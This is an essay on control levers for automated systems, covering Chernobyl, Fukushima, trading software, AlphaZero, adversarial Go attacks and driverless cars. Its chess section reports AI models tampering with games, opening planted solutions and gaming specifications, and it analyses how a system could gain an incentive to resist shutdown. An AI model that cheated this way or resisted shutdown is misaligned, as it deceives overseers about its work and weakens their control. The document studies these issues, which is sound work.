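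The operators also had no practical way to monitor the danger. Safety depended on how much absorbing rod remained in the core, and the rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure, and the automatic protection did not use it. The staff thought the minimum was there to keep the power even across the core. Wiener had worried that an operator with a working switch would learn too late when to use it, whereas the operators at Chernobyl could not see that the switch itself had become unsafe.

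In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that a scram, or emergency shutdown, could add reactivity in an RBMK reactor. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but never made them. Many people apparently believed that the conditions for this effect would never arise.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was wrong to say a high flow of coolant had brought the water entering the core close to boiling. He had an obvious interest in the verdict, but his objection does not bear on the flaw in the control rods. INSAG-7 also severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot.

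After the accident, engineers added fixed absorbers to the remaining RBMKs and switched to more highly enriched fuel, which weakened the steam effect. They also made the scram faster, displayed the rod margin in the control room, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

### Fukushima: the heat after the stop

The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction ends. This decay heat is about 6 to 7% of full power just after shutdown, and falls to roughly 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power, about the size of Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, 0.5% is 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 17 tonnes of cold water every hour. Control rods cannot reduce decay heat, because radioactive decay does not depend on neutrons.

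Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, sensors detected the shaking, the control rods went in and the chain reactions stopped as designed. The earthquake also cut the power lines to the site, but the diesel generators started and cooling continued. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami that ran up to 14 or 15 metres swept over sea walls built for a 5.5-metre tsunami. It knocked out the power from every diesel generator except one. In Units 1 and 2, it also flooded the batteries that ran the instruments and valves.

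Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose from the reactor into pipes inside a tank of cold water, condensed there and ran back down by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. Minutes before the wave arrived, the operators had closed a valve to stop this system, as their procedures required, because it was cooling the reactor too quickly. When the batteries failed, other valves in the loop probably closed too, because they were designed to shut if control power was lost. That design was also fail-safe, but for a broken pipe, where closed valves keep radioactive steam from escaping. The operators later tried to restart the system from the control room and failed.

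The three cores lasted for very different lengths of time, depending on what cooling remained.

| Reactor | Cooling after the tsunami | Estimated start of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Almost none | 4–5 hours after the tsunami |
| Unit 2 | A pump driven by the reactor's own steam, for about 68 hours | About 76 hours |
| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps in turn, controlled from batteries | About 43 hours |

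The pump in Unit 2 ran without batteries or operators for far longer than the four hours its designers had required. But a steam-driven pump could not cool a reactor indefinitely, and in each unit the crew eventually needed another source of water. Their fire engines could pump water into a reactor only if its pressure was below about 8 bar, and Unit 1 was still near 70 bar that evening. To lower the pressure, the crew had to open relief valves, which needed electricity and compressed air they did not have. The overheated fuel cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

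The plant had plenty of spare equipment, but the flood disabled much of it at once. Three of its 13 diesel generators were air-cooled and could run without the wrecked seawater pumps. Two of these failed because their electrical equipment was in a basement. The third stood on higher ground and kept Unit 6 cool. Crews later connected it to Unit 5 through a line that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had installed about a decade earlier.

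Like the RBMK designers, TEPCO had a warning. Before the accident, its trial calculation with a newer earthquake model gave flood levels close to those of 2011. The company was still studying the matter and had added no further protection. The IAEA report blames a widespread belief in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

### Speed, independence and the heat left over

Rods can control a reactor only if its power rises slowly enough for them to move in time. An RBMK's rods take 18 seconds to insert. That would be tolerable in the worked example, where power would rise by about 30% in that time even before the rods took effect, but it would be far too slow to help if power grew by a factor of e every tenth of a second. A TRIGA pulse ends before a safety rod could do much, so at that speed the reactor depends on the physics of its fuel.

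Chernobyl's operators kept the reactor running by moving the same rods that served as its emergency stop. This made the stop unreliable, although they had not broken it or switched it off. INSAG-7 criticised this dual use because it made safety depend on the operators' judgement of where to leave the rods. A stop is more reliable if ordinary operation cannot impair it. Testing it only under mild conditions is not enough, because the RBMK's rods worked well from most positions and became dangerous only in a state that few people expected.

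At Fukushima, shutting down the reactors also cut off the plant's own supply of electricity just when it needed electricity for cooling. How much planning a shutdown requires depends on what it leaves behind. A small TRIGA leaves so little heat that air can carry it away. The IAEA training text cites a calculation in which a reactor loses all its water after a long run at 2 megawatts, and its fuel reaches only about 490°C, far below the temperature at which the cladding would fail. A power reactor can produce over a thousand times as much heat, so its operators need water, a way to get it into the core, and a source of power that will survive the disaster that forced the shutdown. Anyone stopping a deployed AI model that other people's work relies on also has to consider what the shutdown will leave behind.

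## Automated trading: software that acts faster than people can stop it

A trading program decides when to buy or sell on an exchange, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the orders itself. According to the exchange operator CME Group, such a program needs no human intervention once a firm has deployed it, though someone should monitor it. Many of these programs do routine work, such as splitting a pension fund's large sell order into hundreds of small ones so that the sale doesn't push the price down.

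By 2010 the fastest programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, and in that time such a program could place 250 orders. The programs can affect the outside world only by placing, changing or cancelling orders, but an order commits real money. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, gave the example of a faulty program that keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. If the staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, a real broker had a much worse failure.

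### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router went wrong on 1 August 2012.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors that day, and Knight had written code to take part. To switch the code on, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that travels with an order. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled a customer's order, and nobody tested the old function afterwards. In late July 2012, a technician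 copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept trading on customer orders it had already filled. The router made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. Stopping the router did not reverse these trades, and Knight lost about $460 million on the unwanted positions.

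From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. Several sources fed this account, so staff could not quickly tell which one was at fault. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

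The new code was an obvious possible cause, and the technology team removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Unlike the operator Wiener imagined, Knight's staff knew early that something was wrong, but they did not know what to switch off. Disconnecting the whole router from the market would have stopped the trading without any diagnosis, but Knight had no written guidance on when to do that.

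Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit might have stopped the router almost at once. Knight did have an automatic shutdown elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

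Two years before the fault in Knight's software, the whole US market fell and recovered within minutes, although one of the main programs involved was working as its owner intended. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings and describes a mutual fund group that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

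The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. This rule is sensible on a calm day, when heavy volume means plenty of buyers, but in a panic the volume comes from a rush to sell, and the rule makes the program sell faster. High-frequency trading firms were also passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to hold the contracts.

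The Dow Jones index fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the US exchanges and their advisers, about one in seven securities fell at least 10% below its 2:40 price, and some traded at a penny. At about 2:45, an automatic safeguard at CME detected a rapid 5% fall in the E-mini and paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices then turned, and the market recovered most of its loss within minutes. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, though one episode can't prove it. Five seconds gives new buy orders plenty of time to arrive, but it is hardly long enough for a person to reconsider a trade.

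The stock exchanges had their own market-wide halt, but it did not trigger. It required a 10% fall, and even then the rules at the time did not allow it after 2:30 p.m.

### Limits on each broker

Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. This practice, which traders called naked access, saved them time. In November 2010, the SEC adopted *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate earlier orders. These financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them to trade faster.

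The rule already applied to Knight on the day its router failed. To comply, Knight's staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could make a similar mistake. The SEC found that a simple second check of the July installation could have prevented the router's failure.

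### Halting the whole market

The US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow had fallen 22.6% in one day the previous October. They first set the triggers in points, so each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the Dow in 1988. By October 1997, when a halt took effect for the first time, the exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points, but that was only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry thought that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that traders had rushed to sell before the second halt shut them out.

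The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and lowered them after the 2010 crash. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13% below, though neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall from that close ends trading for the day. A data service checks the index every second and sends the halt signal automatically.

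These rules went unused until March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7% halt four times in ten days.

| March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The signal stopped more than 9,000 securities each time. CME did not receive it automatically, so its staff listened in on a conference call and halted the linked futures by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime.

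The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market and done no harm, though its members were judging a system they ran themselves. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reached a similar but slightly less favourable conclusion. It found that just after each reopening, share prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most.

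China had much less success. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%, as BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports. The rule closed the market twice in its first week. The second time, on 7 January, trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the regulator, who said the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect".

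Critics blamed a magnet effect, in which traders who see the index nearing a trigger hurry to sell before the halt locks them in. The Chinese rule had the same features that people had blamed in 1997: low triggers, set close together, with the second closing the market for the day. But some researchers who examined intraday prices found no magnet effect. The US exchanges found none in 2020 either, at the wider 7% and 13% triggers, although four halts are not much evidence and the index never came near 20%. Whoever is right about China, a halt differs from a boiler's safety valve because traders know where the limit is and can act before the index reaches it.

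### Trading programs that learn

Knight's router followed rules that programmers had written. Some newer trading programs use reinforcement learning, and the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated what might happen when several such programs trade in the same market.

In the simulation, a few informed traders know something about what an asset is worth, while others trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. When the informed traders buy heavily, the price rises towards the true value and leaves them less profit on each share. They would earn more together if they all held back, but each could earn more by trading more while the others hold back.

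*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact figures for a simple version with two informed traders. When the two compete, each orders 0.71 shares for every dollar by which the asset is undervalued, and the price on average moves two-thirds of the way to the true value. In a cartel, each orders only 0.53, the price moves halfway, and each trader earns an eighth more than under competition. If the market maker's pricing stays the same, a trader who cheats on the cartel for one round can earn another 12.5%, while the partner's profit drops by a quarter. A cartel therefore usually needs some way to punish cheats.

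Dou and colleagues used trading programs that learn through Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of how well every action has paid in every situation. It usually picks the action with the best record but sometimes tries another at random. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and they made more money than they would have by competing.

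How the programs held back depended on the market. Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the last price showed whether everyone had held back. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, which punished any program that had not held back. In noisier markets, they held back by mistake. An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program then stopped placing such orders, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

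Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper itself rules out. Competition law mostly supports his objection, since its test is communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues regard that as a gap in the law. But people who trade against these programs get worse prices whether or not it counts as collusion.

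Whether the programs would punish cheating matters more, because it affects the remedy. Tran and Yu tested this by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single round, and comparing its rival's behaviour with the original. In their main trading test, the Q-learners had moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, yet the rival did not react and the cheating was profitable. This matches the "artificial stupidity" route, and a better learning method removed the problem. With less noise, the rival responded, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. In a separate game where firms set prices, Q-learners punished a price cut with a deeper one, and the firm that cut its price first lost money by doing so.

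A small language model trained against copies of itself reached cartel-level profits through a fixed habit, and it ordered the same amount when it had no rival. GPT-5.5, without special training, traded close to the competitive level.

All this evidence comes from simulations, so it does not show that learning programs collude on real exchanges. If they did, the present limits would do little to stop them. Programs that hold back send smaller orders than competitors would and move prices less, so they would pass a broker's checks and never set off a halt. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises another danger. Markets can absorb many mistakes by individual traders when those mistakes are independent, but programs built on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake at once. The market could then crash even if each firm stayed within its own limit.

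### A checkpoint outside the program

The safeguards that work on trading programs are outside the code that produces the orders. An order becomes a trade only if an exchange accepts it, so a broker can reject one program's orders and exchanges can stop everyone's orders. They can do this without understanding what went wrong inside the program, which Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to work out.

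The check must also run as fast as the program it guards against. Knight's router would have made about 27,000 trades in the 18 seconds that Chernobyl's control rods took to go in fully. People can set the limits beforehand and decide afterwards when to restart, but the stop has to be automatic.

Such a check is possible because trading software has a narrow function. Every order has a price and a quantity, and another program can compare both with a limit almost instantly. The check doesn't catch collusion, because no single order looks wrong. An AI agent that writes emails, edits code and makes purchases has no such standard output, and many of its harmful actions would look ordinary one at a time.

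Finally, the checkpoint must be hard to bypass. Everyone who trades on a US exchange must go through a broker, so the SEC could end naked access with one rule. The exchanges have also agreed in advance when they will all halt trading. AI agents, however, act through thousands of separate websites and companies, and governments are only starting to settle who may order an AI model stopped. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can still put a checkpoint between the agent and the internet, but somebody who downloads a model can run it without one.

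## Game-playing programs: a superhuman goal-seeker inside a closed world

Brokers and exchanges surround trading programs with checks because those programs can lose real money. Chess programs don't need such checks. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, pursues victory far more skilfully than any person, yet anyone can safely switch it off in the middle of a game. Since it plainly has a goal, its safety must come from another lever, its confinement to a closed world. Confinement does not make a program reliable, as attacks on a similar Go program have shown, and it fails for general-purpose models that play chess through an ordinary computer.

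### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero receives information only about the game it is playing. In chess, its input is the current position, the previous seven positions, and a few other facts the rules depend on, such as whether castling is still legal (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The program's only actions are moves. Its neural network gives a probability to each of 4,672 moves (73 ways of moving a piece from each of the 64 squares), and the program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The network also estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

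AlphaZero improves on these first guesses by searching. From the current position, the program follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, have led to good positions so far, and have seldom been tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome, and the program adds that estimate to the record of every move that led there. It does this 800 times per move in training and far more often in a match, where it then plays the move it has tried most.

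Training begins with random numbers in the network. The program plays itself, and the rules give each finished game a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the forecast. If the network estimated 0.6 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56; if the player won, it is 0.16. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, get closer to those from the search, π, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search took hundreds of tries to find. The last term keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large.

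After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. In the minute allowed for each move, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion.

### Why it does not guard its off switch

AlphaZero cannot form a plan to prevent its own shutdown, however long it searches. Many researchers expect goal-directed systems to resist shutdown because a system that is off cannot achieve its goal, and AlphaZero can't win a game after its computer is unplugged. But it compares moves only by the positions they lead to, and no chess position represents the computer, its operator or a power cut. None of its 4,672 moves affects them either. A faster computer would only make the program better at chess.

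Training does not create a tendency to stay on by accident. An interrupted game never reaches a final position, so it provides no score to learn from. The formula also contains no term for staying on.

AlphaZero could, in principle, learn to avoid one kind of stopping. Silver and colleagues cut off very long training games and scored them as draws, and the chess program's inputs include the number of moves played. The program could learn to win sooner, before the limit, because the cut-off turns a winning position into a draw, the inputs show the cut-off approaching, and the program's moves affect whether the game lasts that long. The computer's off switch has none of these features, but an engineer who added them would give the program an incentive to avoid being switched off.

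The argument relies only on the program's inputs, its outputs and how training scores it. Anyone can read these in the design, so the argument holds even though nobody can fully explain why the network ranks one move above another.

Fixed function is the lever that keeps AlphaZero safe. Unlike a microwave oven, it has a goal and responds to each of its opponent's moves in order to win, but it can pursue that goal only on the board.

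This protection comes from the trained program, not the training method. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong, because one design mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot take a Go board as input. Reinforcement learning can also train systems with a far wider range of inputs and actions.

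### Superhuman play with blind spots

A program can stay within its function and still perform it badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program the public could download at the time. KataGo had been trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Like any player, the attacker could only place stones or pass, but it could also check how KataGo's network would respond to a position.

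The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added one rule to KataGo, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker with about 14% of KataGo's training computing power, and it won every game against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 games out of 50.

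The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by steering it into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

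KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions of this type. The attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. New attackers beat all three defences. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

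| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on the weak positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
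| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and extra search usually helped. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when it used 512 search steps, but in 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any single known attack, but the defended programs lost to variations that a human player would handle as easily as the original. The May 2024 network was the newest KataGo they tested, so later versions may resist attacks better.

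None of these failures hurt anyone, because the worst possible result was a lost game. A fixed function limits the harm a blind spot can cause, but this is much less reassuring when the function itself is dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences.

### Chess on an open computer

In early 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, gave general-purpose models the same goal as AlphaZero, to win at chess. The models played against Stockfish, which was far too strong for them. Fortune (2025) reports that the models had general access to a computer, which they used to enter their moves, and that some tampered with the game instead of playing it out.

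OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, according to the first published figures, which Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* reproduces. The researchers later revised these rates. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Two models without that training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheated only when the researchers prompted them to. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

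The model's reasoning had some merit, since it had been told to beat an opponent that it could not beat by playing. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such wording matters by running a similar chess test on newer models, with twenty games for each version of the prompt. When the prompt asked the models to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra turned to outside help in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. Changing one sentence to ask about chess ability "with other players" reduced the rates to 15% and 0%. Much of the cheating in tests like Palisade's may therefore come from giving models an impossible task, though GPT-6 Astra still cheated in some games after the change.

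Phan and colleagues also built their own board-game test, in which the model plays chess or Go against another model from a favourable position and could plausibly win without cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated, while GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, and Grok 4.7 in all of them. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt stopped GPT-6 Astra from cheating at chess, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of its chess games.

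Not cheating at board games is weak evidence that a model won't cheat at other work. Claude Opus 5.5 opened a planted solution in 62% of its mathematical research tasks. The surrounding software also matters. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, never cheated in the board games when it ran in its maker's own software, but cheated in 26% of them in a general-purpose alternative.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made AlphaZero strong, seems to make this problem worse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They counted how often each model scored well by doing something its users did not intend, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. The rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. AlphaZero's training also rewarded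 any way of winning, but AlphaZero could only make chess moves.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. People have to measure that tendency again for each new model and setting, but they don't need to measure AlphaZero's tendency to tamper, because it has no means of tampering.

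### A closed list of moves and a world that ends at the board

AlphaZero's fixed function depended on a closed set of actions and a model of the world limited to the board. The closed set of actions prevents tampering. If Palisade's software had accepted only legal chess moves, o1-preview could still have written about winning unfairly, but it could not have tampered with the game.

AlphaZero has no reason to tamper with its controls, and its search would not look for gaps in them, because it cannot represent anything beyond the board. A language model that may only send chess moves has still learned about computers, operators and off switches from its training text. The restriction is reliable only if it has no gaps, and a capable model may find one that its developers missed.

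Neither condition requires a small world. Chess has around 10⁴⁷ possible positions, too many to inspect, but an engineer can be sure without looking that all of them are chess positions. An AI agent with a web browser has no such boundary. Developers can shorten an agent's list of permitted actions, but each removal also reduces the work the agent can do, and customers pay for agents largely because they can write code, send messages and use websites built for people.

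## Driverless cars: a learned system held to one function

A driverless car can do little more than steer, brake, accelerate and signal, so its list of actions is almost as short as a chess program's. But unlike on a chessboard, anything may turn up on a street, and a bad move can kill somebody. The car's software is also largely learned, so an engineer can't look up what it will do when a mattress slides off the truck ahead. Companies have still put such cars on public roads, by fitting older control levers around the learned software.

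The best-known operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

### Where the car may drive

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a car may drive itself. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, so they need no human supervision inside this domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but none exists, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The Level 2 systems in many private cars rely on a different lever, a driver who must watch the road constantly. IIHS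 warns that drivers' attention wanders because this task is so monotonous.

A company that keeps its cars on slow streets also limits the danger from speed, because the software has much more room for a late decision. A car that brakes at a rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 7 metres per second per second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 60 metres from 65.

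Waymo maps an area in detail before its cars drive there alone, and the cars accept only trips within that area. The company has enlarged this domain in steps. Its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. In a new city, specialists first sit behind the wheel, then employees ride alone, and then the public can book rides. Passengers in California could not take freeway trips until November 2025. A year later, Waymo offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

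The domain gives the car a fixed function, but only software, not a physical limit, keeps a Waymo car off a closed road. When a limit is a line on the map, ordinary code can enforce it by comparing the car's position with the line. But a fog bank or a lane closed by a road crew ten minutes ago is not on the map. The car has to recognise such conditions using learned perception, so limits that depend on them are only as reliable as that perception.

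### Checks and helpers

Engineers can put a conventional program between the learned software and the brakes. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call such a program a guard in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), and recommend using one where producing a good answer is hard but checking one is simpler. A guard for a car could measure the distance to the nearest object in its path and apply the brakes whenever that distance came close to the car's stopping distance. It would not need to distinguish a child from a dustbin, and engineers could test it far more thoroughly than the software that plans the route.

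The same guard would not catch a mistake about what cones or signs mean. A car that enters a closed lane may have half a mile of empty road ahead, so it would pass the distance check. To catch the mistake, the guard would have to interpret the cones and signs itself, which would take much the same learned perception as the software it was checking.

Waymo employs remote staff to help its cars in confusing situations. A car can send them a request to confirm its next move, but its software still controls the steering and brakes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

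### The safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

The benchmark starts from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo's analysts then made two adjustments, both of which raise the human figure. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they scaled up the police count by a factor of roughly 1.5. Without this scaling, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. They also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, and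 the result does not depend on the first, because crashes in which an airbag opened are also 82% rarer, and Waymo did not scale up that benchmark.

Waymo's staff published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method for an outside check, *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% of the crashes met this test. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

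| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes to 2024, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | −84% | +4% (few crashes) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | −87% | Not studied |
| All | 271.3 | −82% | −68% |

The two analyses differ most on Austin, where Teoh and colleagues had few crashes to count. They also differ widely on San Francisco, which matters far more to Waymo's total. The city accounts for 30% of the miles but almost 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, because the human benchmark there is so high. The analyses differ partly because they count different crashes in different years. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland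 and other places where Waymo did not operate, which probably makes its cars look worse than they are.

Both comparisons favor the cars in some ways. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The record up to 2024 contains no deaths, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none, since human drivers on those roads have a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

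Even so, two groups using different methods both found a large reduction, and these biases seem unlikely to explain all of it. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on city streets. Both groups excluded freeways, so the comparison doesn't apply there.

### When stopping is the hazard

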